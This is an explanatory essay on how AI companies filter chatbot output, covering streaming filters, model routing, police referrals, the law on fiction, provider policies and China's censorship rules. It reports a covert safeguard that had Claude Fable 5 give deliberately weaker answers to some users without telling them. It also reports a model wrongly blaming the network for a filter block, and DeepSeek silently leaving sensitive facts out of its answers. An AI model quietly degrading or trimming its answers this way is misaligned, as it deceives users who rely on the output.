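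DeepSeek blocked 230 of the 1,200 attempts, and about 62% of those blocks came after it had begun sending the reply. On DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, part of an answer sometimes appeared briefly before an error message replaced it. DeepSeek's and Qwen's servers had usually sent almost the whole reply by then, so withdrawing it saved little computing.

Input filters almost always blocked the same questions on every attempt, but output filters were less consistent. In 349 cases, an output filter blocked the answer to a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five in only 29 of those cases. A model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain whatever the filter reacts to. A user who asks again may therefore get an answer and reasonably conclude that the first failure was a glitch.

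### Passing the request to another model

Switching to another model after a filter flags a request lets the conversation continue. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged requests about cyberattacks go to the older Opus 4.8. The app uses the substitute for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, but the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again.

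Users can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses after a flag, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 and 5.5 without offering another model.

Routing flagged requests to a weaker model suits dangers that depend on the model's skill, since a weaker model gives an attacker less help. It does little to prevent text that any competent model can write, such as insults. Latitude had a different reason for sending flagged AI Dungeon requests to its own models in 2021, which was that OpenAI did not control those models.

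OpenAI sends some users' messages to a different model to give them a more careful answer. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT had begun testing this switch for conversations that turned sensitive or emotional (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch applies to one message at a time. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) gives signs of acute distress as an example and says that mental health experts guided the updates.

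Anthropic tells users each time it switches models and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT's switches became obvious only if the user asked about them. A user who didn't already suspect a switch would have little reason to ask. Someone in distress may not want a notice about software in the middle of a conversation, but users also deserve to know why a familiar chatbot has suddenly changed its tone.

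### Blocked names and copied text

Some filters look for one exact phrase. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the company soon lifted the block.

A few other names had the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name is a quick way to stop a model from repeating a false accusation, which may be why OpenAI did it. It also stops the model from writing anything true about that person, or anything about other people with the same name.

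Microsoft's filters for known text and code compare a reply with a collection of existing works. Owners of lyrics, articles or recipes can ask Microsoft to add their text to the collection. For code, a developer can choose to block matches or only label them. The label includes the name of the code's licence and a link to a public repository containing the code, so a programmer can credit the source or follow the licence terms. A label is often more useful than a block, because text that matches an existing work may still be legal to use.

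The choice of streaming mode may also affect a customer's legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over its models' output, but it may require them to use the code filter. The promise may not apply if the asynchronous filter flags copied material only after the app has displayed it.

### What the user learns

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with one safeguard that users couldn't see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document about the model but didn't notify users when they received such an answer. The company expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

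Researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would instead send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 visibly.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's defence of secrecy. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust before release. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and launch it sooner, with very few false positives. The argument has some force, because attackers can learn something from every notice about what triggers the safeguard. But users can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and a quietly weakened answer can do more damage than a block if someone relies on it.

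Generic errors are less deceptive but can still mislead. In one test by Ablove and colleagues, Qwen wrote an answer about China's leader, then replaced it with a message that first cited a connection problem and then mentioned a "content security warning". DeepSeek's notice for a blocked question looked so much like an ordinary refusal that the researchers had to examine the network traffic to tell the two apart. In AI Studio, one user saw the words "Content blocked" above a reply from Gemini that denied there were any filters and attributed the problem to the network. A model normally receives no information about what a separate filter has done, so its explanation is a guess.

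A user who sees only a vague message, such as "something went wrong", may also resend the same story several times. After a filter stops Claude mid-reply, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the problem, because otherwise the model will keep refusing. Repeated attempts can cost money, since Microsoft and Anthropic both charge for text generated before a filter stopped it. For some subjects, including biology, Anthropic also charges for requests it blocks before the model has written anything, which it says helps to disrupt coordinated attacks.

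When Anthropic stops a reply, it sends the developer a category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. The developer decides how much of this to show users. Showing the category lets users correct a misunderstanding and doesn't reveal which words triggered the filter.

Notices about individual blocks don't show users when the rules change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system built to track refusals over time because companies change their moderation often and explain little. Such tracking is a better guide to these changes than complaints, since people can complain only about changes they notice.

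### Human review, suspension and the police

Most flags never reach a person, but OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when its automated systems detect signs that someone may be planning violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that automated systems can miss intent and nuance. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, ask for closer review or decide that the user has broken the rules. For serious violations, the company aims to revoke access immediately, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, though users can appeal.

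In 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. Many readers were furious to learn that staff could read their chats. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI said at the time that it did not report people at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

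OpenAI soon faced the opposite complaint, that it had not reported a user to the police. In February 2026, police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June without contacting the police. OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that its automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a report.

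Human review therefore worked as OpenAI had designed it, and the company still didn't warn the police. A lower threshold might have led to a report, but it would also send the police more often to people writing crime fiction or venting anger.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The number alone can't show whether OpenAI has lowered its threshold for reporting or how many of the people reported were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027 and to let ChatGPT end conversations that are fixated on violence.

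The consultant Markus Brinsa writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic also voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, and that it has published no threshold for doing so. One case reportedly involved a threat against the company's chief executive.

These reports are separate from police requests for data. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI gives governments user information only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025).

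Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when their teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

ChatGPT now responds in stages to requests that sexualise children. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that it shows a warning, directs the user to specialised support and suspends the account for 24 hours. Repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently. If the filter makes a mistake, a short suspension is easier to correct than a permanent ban. This matters because AI Dungeon's first system banned some players over text the model had written.

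OpenAI released a new classifier for abusive images on the same day, built with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material from online services. Human reviewers use its scores as a guide. In early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, so reviewers would look at about half as many images and skip only harmless ones.

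## Who decides what gets blocked?

When a developer builds a story game on another company's model and sells subscriptions through phone app stores, that company and the app stores can each require the game to block certain text. The developer then sets rules for its players.

| Who sets the rule | What they can require | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and courts | Blocking of unlawful text, safeguards for minors | Damages, fines, court orders, occasionally prosecution |
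| The provider | Compliance with its usage rules | The developer loses the model |
| App stores | No pornography, a suitable age rating, a way to report bad text | The store rejects an update or removes the app |
| Payment companies | No sales that are illegal or could embarrass the card brand | The developer can't take card payments |
| The developer | Compliance with the game's own rules | The player loses features or the account |
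| The user | Nothing, but can change some settings, appeal or leave | The developer loses a subscriber |

In 2021, OpenAI demanded that Latitude add a filter or lose access to GPT-3. US law alone would probably have required much less.

### Fiction about minors in US and Canadian law

The US federal statutes on child sexual abuse material apply to images. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban such images even when they aren't legally obscene, because making them harms a real child. Written descriptions remained protected unless they were obscene. A prosecutor who objects to a story made only of words therefore has to prove obscenity, which under *Miller v. California* (1973) means showing all of the following:

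1. The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. The work describes sexual conduct, as defined by law, in a patently offensive way.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Words alone can meet this test, as the Supreme Court said on the same day in *Kaplan v. California*, a case about a book without pictures. In 2008 Karen Fletcher, who ran a website of stories about child abuse, pleaded guilty to federal obscenity charges, though such prosecutions are rare. Under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), people may keep obscene writing at home, but sending it over the internet can be a crime. This difference matters for a language model service because it sends every reply to its reader. However, the crime requires knowledge, and it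 is hard to say who knowingly sends a story that a model has only just written.

Canada's Criminal Code bans writing whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18, and possession is an offence too. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court upheld the law but made an exception for writing that a person creates alone and keeps private. That exception may not protect someone who writes with a language model, because the model writes part of the text. The law also allows a defence for works with a legitimate artistic purpose. In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted Yvan Godbout, a horror novelist charged over a scene of abuse, and ruled part of the law on written material unconstitutional.

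A provider with customers in both countries has good reason to adopt one strict rule for everyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans sexualising minors even in fiction and role-play, and defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction". A filter couldn't apply the American test, because a jury considers a whole work and the standards of a community, while a filter may have only a few paragraphs.

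### Companion chatbots and minors

US states have begun to regulate chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A company that offers such a chatbot must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

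If the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law exempts a chatbot in a video game, but only if it discusses only the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A game like AI Dungeon, where players can type anything, would have difficulty qualifying. Its developer could still argue that a narrator isn't a companion, though that argument is weaker if the player keeps returning to the same character.

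New York brought in a similar law in November 2025, which requires chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine and companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. On the day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill because he feared the stricter one could keep minors from using such products at all. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate that same month, proposed an explicit ban on AI companions for minors. Other countries regulate chatbots through broader online safety laws. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) points users to separate explanations of how the company complies with such laws in Britain, Australia and Brazil.

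Providers' rules for young users go further than SB 243, which doesn't forbid sexual writing as such. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, as well as "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". Read literally, the roleplay rule could stop a fifteen-year-old from fighting an ogre in a text adventure. OpenAI probably means to ban something more serious, but developers have to guess what the rule allows.

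### Is chatbot output protected speech?

In the United States, legislators' power to make companies block lawful text written by a chatbot depends partly on whether the First Amendment protects that text. If it does, such a law has to pass a demanding constitutional test, which leaves legislators much less freedom than they would otherwise have.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early case on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion app, after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, died by suicide in 2024. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the output was protected speech and that users had a right to receive it. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared at that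 stage to hold that the output was speech. In her view, the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

This was a preliminary ruling by a trial judge, so it binds no other court. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on the question.

The company's argument is stronger than the ruling might suggest. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, much like a newspaper's editing. A provider that trains a model to follow a long written policy also makes editorial choices. But no person at the company chooses or even reads a particular reply. In the same case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a platform's owners express anything when they leave such decisions to an AI tool.

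The First Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't protect a user whose story is stopped by a private company's filter. The company can refuse to generate lawful text for almost any reason.

### App stores and payment companies

Apple's App Store rules ban pornographic apps, and their definition of pornography includes "explicit descriptions" of sexual activity, so the ban covers text. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. A developer that ignores either company's rules can lose access to a large share of the world's phone users.

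App stores can also demand a filter. In March 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had held up an update to BlueMail, an email app with an AI writing tool, because the tool might produce text unsuitable for children. Apple asked the developer to restrict the app to users aged 17 and over or to add a filter. Apple approved the update after the developer assured it that the app already had a filter.

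Governments can also pressure developers through app stores. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes how Chinese app stores offer only a few government-approved VPN apps. In August 2023, shortly before new Chinese rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

Payment companies can influence what gets blocked because a subscription business can't survive without card payments. In July 2025, after an Australian campaign group complained about games depicting sexual violence, the game store Steam removed many sexual titles. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult works from search, including text-only ones. Valve, which owns Steam, said payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Mastercard denied requiring restrictions on any game, so the stores' customers couldn't tell who had made the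 decision.

Neither dispute was about text from a language model, but subscriptions to a story app depend on the same card networks. The rule Valve cited bans patently offensive material without serious artistic value. It gives examples, such as images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour or the sexual exploitation of a minor, but the ban isn't limited to them. A cautious developer may therefore block more than the card companies would have asked for.

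### What providers forbid

All the large Western providers ban sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives this rule its highest level of authority, so no instruction can override it. In one example, a hidden prompt tells the model that it is in a testing mode without safety rules, and the model should still refuse. It may instead offer a story without sexual detail about the psychological and legal consequences of abuse.

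Providers differ much more over depictions of sex between adults. Anthropic bans depictions of sex acts and "erotic chats" for every customer. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids content made for pornography or sexual gratification but allows exceptions on artistic or educational grounds. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which governs the chatbot Grok, bans pornographic likenesses of people but has no general rule against sexual text about adults.

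OpenAI has loosened the broad ban on arousing content that it introduced in 2021. Its current usage rules don't forbid sexual writing about adults. However, the October 2025 Model Spec tells the model not to write erotica or extreme gore except in appropriate contexts such as art, science or news. A user can therefore ask for an explicit scene without breaking the usage rules, but the model may still decline to write it.

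The Model Spec has looser rules for text that users supply. The model may translate, summarise or correct gory or erotic passages, as long as it adds no new gory or erotic content. OpenAI reasons that helping with text the user already has creates little extra risk. For example, the model could correct the grammar in a novelist's chapter even if it would have refused to write that chapter.

Whether violent content is allowed mostly depends on its purpose. Anthropic forbids content that promotes, trivialises or glorifies graphic violence. This rule can allow a war novel but is harder to apply to a comic horror story.

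OpenAI is stricter than its rivals on politics. It bans campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic's rules focus on deception, such as fake statements by candidates or false information about voting. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that Anthropic had eased its earlier limits on political content.

| Provider | Sexual text about adults | Violence | Politics |
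|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage rules allow it, but the model avoids erotica in most contexts | Bans use for violence; the model avoids extreme gore in most contexts | Bans campaign messages at scale, lobbying and election interference |
| Anthropic | Banned | Bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence | Bans deception about candidates, voting and elections |
| Google | Banned if made for sexual gratification, with possible exceptions | Bans inciting violence, with possible exceptions | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
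| SpaceXSI | No specific rule | Bans promoting critical harm to human life | No specific rule on campaigning |

A filter can't enforce some of these rules by checking individual replies. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows a campaign to use the company's models to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write individual messages to voters, even if a person checks each one before it goes out. Whether a paragraph is allowed could therefore depend on how the campaign uses it. To enforce the rule, OpenAI has to look at an account's activity over time, which means monitoring users more.

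The model's own rules also distinguish general from personal persuasion. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but not an appeal tailored to him. OpenAI explains that anyone could otherwise get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence.

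### What a developer can loosen

A provider can restrict content separately through its policy, its filter and its model, and a developer may need all three to allow it. According to Google's *Safety settings*, developers using Gemini can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. These filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 because Google considers the model safe enough without them. But an app with the sexual content filter off must still obey Google's ban on pornography.

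Google's adjustable filters, like OpenAI's scores, measure how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although most people would find the second worse. A developer who loosens the filter a little may therefore let through more severe text than expected.

Developers cannot turn off every block. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms covered by permanent protections. The fixed filters on Google's cloud service cover child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information, according to the company's *Safety and content filters*.

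Microsoft gives developers less freedom. Any customer can set the filters to block only high-severity text, but turning them off requires approval. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, only "managed customers" can apply, and it is currently impossible to become one.

The permanent block on high-severity text can be a serious obstacle for fiction. Microsoft includes not only detailed sex scenes at this level but also references to forced labour, domestic servitude and stalking, with no exception for novels or history. A developer without special approval could choose the loosest filter settings and still have a novel about slavery blocked.

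In the Model Spec, OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Roughly this happened to Latitude, whose players left to build a rival. The argument is much weaker for the provider's own rules, because they apply in every app that uses the model.

Developers can't lift OpenAI's rule against erotica; only OpenAI can. Sam Altman announced an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025. Five months later, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that the company had delayed the plan twice and then shelved it indefinitely. Investors and employees helped decide what adults could read, although they are outside the usual chain from lawmaker to user.

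Anthropic can relax its safeguards for approved customers in certain risky fields. It names two programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and neither helps a novelist whose scene breaks the rule on sexual content.

Users have the least control. Microsoft lets people switch off the harmful content filter in a Copilot conversation, for example to analyse an offensive document, but only if their employer's administrator has made the switch available. OpenAI lets users appeal against penalties such as a warning or the loss of their account. Its list of penalties doesn't include blocking a single reply, so a writer may be unable to appeal when one scene is blocked.

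### China's rules on generated text

In China, the state defines much of what a chatbot must block. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Among other things, providers must prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or harms national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. The authorities can suspend a service that fails to comply.

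These duties are broad, so a national standards committee turned them into numbers. Its technical document TC260-003, from February 2024, lists 31 risks and sets tests that a provider should pass before launch:

- The provider keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.
- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those used in a test.
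- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those used in a test.

A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

The limit on wrong refusals makes it harder for a provider to pass by having the chatbot refuse every question about politics. The chatbot therefore has to give some political answers that the state finds acceptable. A filter alone can't produce those answers, so providers have a reason to train the model in what to say.

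*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even for peaceful activity in support of the government. The potential for collective action affected refusals more than agreement with the state did.

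Filters and training both seem to contribute, though it is difficult to measure how much each does. Ablove and colleagues found evidence of filters in the services' network traffic, which showed companies withdrawing answers that the model had already written. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and reports that Qwen3 Max returned error codes for sensitive prompts. This suggests that a filter on the server stopped the prompts before the model could answer.

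But *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found the gap between China and other places even in models whose weights anyone can download. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* also cites research by Naseh and colleagues (2025), who found that DeepSeek R1's censorship carried over to smaller models trained on its output. A filter on DeepSeek's servers can't block text on someone else's computer, so this part of the censorship must come from training. Neither of the two studies from 2026 fully separates the effects of training from those of server filters. Researchers would have to ask the same version of a model the same questions through the company's service and on their own machines.

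Training can have effects that are harder to notice than a block. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek through its official service and found few outright refusals. Instead, the model often mentioned sensitive facts in its written reasoning and then left them out of the answer, so a user who read only the answer would see no sign of the omission. On some subjects, the answer also used more of the language of state media.

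Like Chinese models, Russian and Western ones avoid some political subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* tested 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries in six languages by asking about political figures. All the groups censored some answers, mostly about figures who mattered to the provider's home audience. Western governments don't set refusal quotas, however, and Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to identify content for a government to censor.

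### Who gets the blame

A company that lets forbidden content through can come under pressure from several governments within days. Around the start of 2026, Grok created sexualised images of women and minors on the social network X. On January 2, the French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" content, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). The British regulator Ofcom took action on January 12, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. California's attorney general announced an investigation two days later. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that by January 15 xAI was disabling the feature that produced sexualised images of real people.

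Images draw more outrage than text, and the law treats them more severely. But text can bring similar pressure, as it did in the Garcia case. Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews media for families, warned that in long conversations Grok's companions for teenagers could become as explicit as its adult companions.

Developers may turn to the vendor for support when a filter wrongly blocks text. In February 2026 a developer called JDA asked on Microsoft's forum how to get approval for looser filters, because the violence filter kept stopping a professional tool. JDA had rewritten the tool's instructions in clinical language, but the search results the tool read still triggered the filter. That April, Microsoft's support staff told another developer, Mujtaba, that turning off the filters would avoid false positives in a working product, but that only approved enterprise customers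 could do so.

US law gives providers another reason to block too much rather than too little. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that block material in good faith because they consider it objectionable, even if the material is lawful. It is much less clear that the statute protects a company from liability for text generated by its own model.

Users' anger about wrong blocks does not always reach the company responsible. In 2021, AI Dungeon players gave Latitude's app one-star ratings over a filter that OpenAI had demanded, but OpenAI had no app of its own in that store. Latitude had to answer to players for text the filter wrongly blocked, as well as to OpenAI for anything it missed.

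Commercial pressure can also loosen a filter when the customers are valuable enough. Anthropic rewrote its biology filter within months of launching Fable 5, after the filter had blocked a lot of harmless scientific work. A research laboratory with a large contract has more power to press for such a change than a writer with a monthly subscription, who can do little except cancel.

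## How much should companies block?

A provider can refuse to generate almost any lawful text, but people disagree about how much it should refuse. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts some filtering. The AI Dungeon players who spoke to the press accepted that the company had to moderate, and writers who complain about filters rarely defend instructions for making weapons. The dispute is over text that might do harm or that some readers shouldn't see, and over how closely a company may watch its users to find it.

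A working recipe for a poison is just as dangerous if a character in a novel recites it, so a company can block the recipe whatever the story is about. But most murder scenes contain no such instructions. If they do harm, it is because they change the reader or because someone uses them against another person.

### Harm to real people

The argument for broad blocking is that people can use generated text to harm others. An employee could ask for a sexual story about a colleague and send it round the office. A man could ask for a letter that would frighten his former wife. A human ghostwriter might question or refuse such a request, but a model without safeguards would write a hundred versions in an afternoon. The company can't see where the text goes after it leaves the app, so it can only prevent the harm while the model is writing.

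The usual answer is that these harms require a real victim. A company could forbid sexual stories about real people and threats meant for them, but allow stories about invented characters. This rule would block much less fiction, but a filter can't determine whether "Emma from accounts" is a real person. Blocking every sexual story would solve that problem, but it would also stop users from writing them about invented characters.

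Broad blocking is also meant to protect children. A company often doesn't know who is typing, so it can be certain its filter suits a fourteen-year-old only if it treats every user as fourteen. The US Supreme Court rejected this reasoning for books in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), when it struck down a state law against selling adults anything unsuitable for minors. The court compared the law to burning down a house to roast a pig. The ruling limits only governments, but the same objection applies to companies. It is weaker for an app than for a bookshop because a bookseller can see the customer.

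### Does dark fiction make people worse?

Supporters of broad blocking also worry about how stories affect the people who ask for them. Interactive fiction never runs out, adapts to the user's tastes and lets the user take part, so someone with a dangerous interest could rehearse it every night until it seemed normal.

Others argue that fabricated abuse material might reduce demand for real material and so spare some children. A reader called nasch made this argument in a comment under Techdirt's article on AI Dungeon, adding that no politician would campaign on it, but offered no evidence.

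There is almost no direct evidence on how reading the worst material affects users. Researchers can't ethically assign people to read it, and companies that hold the relevant conversations have published little about what users did afterwards. Both sides of the debate over blocking therefore rely on research on other media.

Some of that research supports substitution, at least for a few hours. The economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna (2009) compared American crime figures with cinema attendance and found that assaults fell by a little over 1% for every million people watching violent films that day. Their main explanation is that people in a cinema aren't out drinking and fighting. The study can't rule out changes in character over many years.

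Research on violent video games has covered longer periods, with mixed results. Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people and found that those who played violent games became slightly more aggressive over time. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) fixed their analysis in advance, studied about 1,000 British teenagers, and found no link between playing violent games and aggression.

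The evidence on sexual abuse of children is mostly about images of real victims. Milton Diamond and colleagues (2011) reported that known cases of abuse fell in the Czech Republic after pornography became legal in 1989, during years when possessing abuse images was not yet a crime. But much else in the country changed in those years too. The Finnish charity Protect Children surveyed people who searched for such images on hidden websites, and more than a third said they had then tried to contact a child. Those respondents chose to answer, and they may have wanted contact before they saw any images.

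None of these studies shows how a story written by a language model affects its reader. A chatbot can continue for months and respond to everything the user types, while a film lasts two hours and is the same for every viewer. That difference could strengthen a harmful habit or make a harmless substitute more satisfying.

Companies have to decide what to block even when evidence is lacking. A ban on sexual fiction involving minors takes little from most users and might prevent a terrible harm, so a cautious company can defend it without proof. Applying the same caution to all fictional violence would rule out thrillers and war novels.

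Besides blocking text, a company can try to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, describes measures of this kind. Some evidence for the approach comes from a British trial that began in 2022, in which Pornhub showed a warning and a chatbot offering confidential support to people who searched for abuse material. An evaluation by the University of Tasmania found that such searches declined.

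### Who is responsible for what the model writes?

A provider might refuse to produce some text even if it harmed nobody. Sam Altman's remark about AI Dungeon, that "this is not the future for AI that any of us want", is closer to a publisher's decision about what to print, since he made no prediction about crime. A company whose model writes the sentences is more involved in the text than a company that sells paper, which has no say in what its customers write.

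Opponents reply that the user directs the writing and the company supplies a tool. That argument applies better to a novelist who dictates each turn of the plot than to a user who types "go on" and gets a scene that nobody requested.

However, the more responsibility a provider accepts for the model's words, the less reason it has to punish users for them. If the company is responsible for the output, it should restrict the model's output and leave the player's account alone, as Latitude now does with private stories.

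### Private fiction and its uses

The strongest argument for blocking fiction narrowly is that a private story has no audience to protect, so a block has to protect either its author or someone outside the app.

A website that hosts a story can remove it once it is posted, when there are readers to protect. Supporters of broad blocking can argue that a private text becomes public as soon as its author copies it to a website, but a company that blocks drafts also blocks everyone who would never have shown theirs to anybody.

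Writers have a further reason to want dark material. On OpenAI's developer forum, in the days of GPT-3, the novelist Ryan Boudinot described his fiction as "often dark, weird, disturbing, and profane" and said he considered it a healthy way to deal with the world's horrors. He had just asked the model for a sweary account of quantum physics in the voice of the comedian Dave Chappelle and was delighted with the result. Nobody had blocked or warned him, but he was worried about what he might write next and asked how to continue without losing access to the model.

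He could still write such passages by hand, so a block would harm him less than a ban on the book would. The harm grows as more people write with these tools, particularly people who can't easily write without them.

Some people also use dark fiction as a kind of therapy, as two AI Dungeon players told Vice. Research on writing without AI modestly supports this. Joanne Frattaroli (2006) combined 146 experiments in which people wrote or talked about their thoughts and feelings, often about upsetting events, and found a small average benefit. Those participants chose all their own words. A program that can take the scene somewhere the player doesn't want to go might help less, or do harm.

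### Expanding rules and watched users

Opponents of broad filters predict that any ban will grow, and OpenAI's broad ban on arousing content in 2021 supported this prediction. Growth is likely because newspapers report the terrible text a filter missed but seldom the harmless text it blocked, and because adding another category takes fairly little work once a company has built a filter. But it isn't certain, since OpenAI later dropped that ban from its usage rules and Anthropic narrowed its biology filter.

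Enforcement also requires a person or a program to examine private text. In Vice, the security researcher who studied AI Dungeon's stories complained that players now had to make "a mental check of whether or not their input is appropriate". Players can feel this pressure even if the filter never makes a mistake, because they don't know who might read what they write.

Supporters of filtering can answer that a program may block a sentence without storing it or showing it to anyone. This removes most of the objection, as long as the company doesn't also want to ban people or call the police. It needs records to do either fairly, and usually a person to read them. A company that blocks text without keeping records will miss someone who reveals a plan for violence over several weeks, and will struggle to find out which blocks were wrong.

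### Replika's sudden change

In 2023, the American company Luka removed a feature that people were already using in its companion app, Replika. Users of the app create a character and talk to it as a friend or partner. On February 3, Italy's data protection authority told Luka to stop processing Italian users' data or risk a fine of $21.5 million. According to The Conversation, the regulator was concerned about children seeing sexual content and about emotionally vulnerable users. Within days, users in every country reported that erotic role-play had disappeared.

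The Italian order probably caused the change, or at least hastened it, since the timing would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. But Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Reuters that neither the order nor pressure from investors was behind the decision. She also said, as The Decoder reported, that the company couldn't yet make an unfiltered chatbot "really safe for everyone". Users replied by collecting Replika advertisements that seemed to promise what the company had removed.

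Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, who had spent three years with a character called Lily Rose and considered himself married to her. In early February, the character began turning him down. It still had the same name and face, so he experienced a company's filter change as rejection by his partner.

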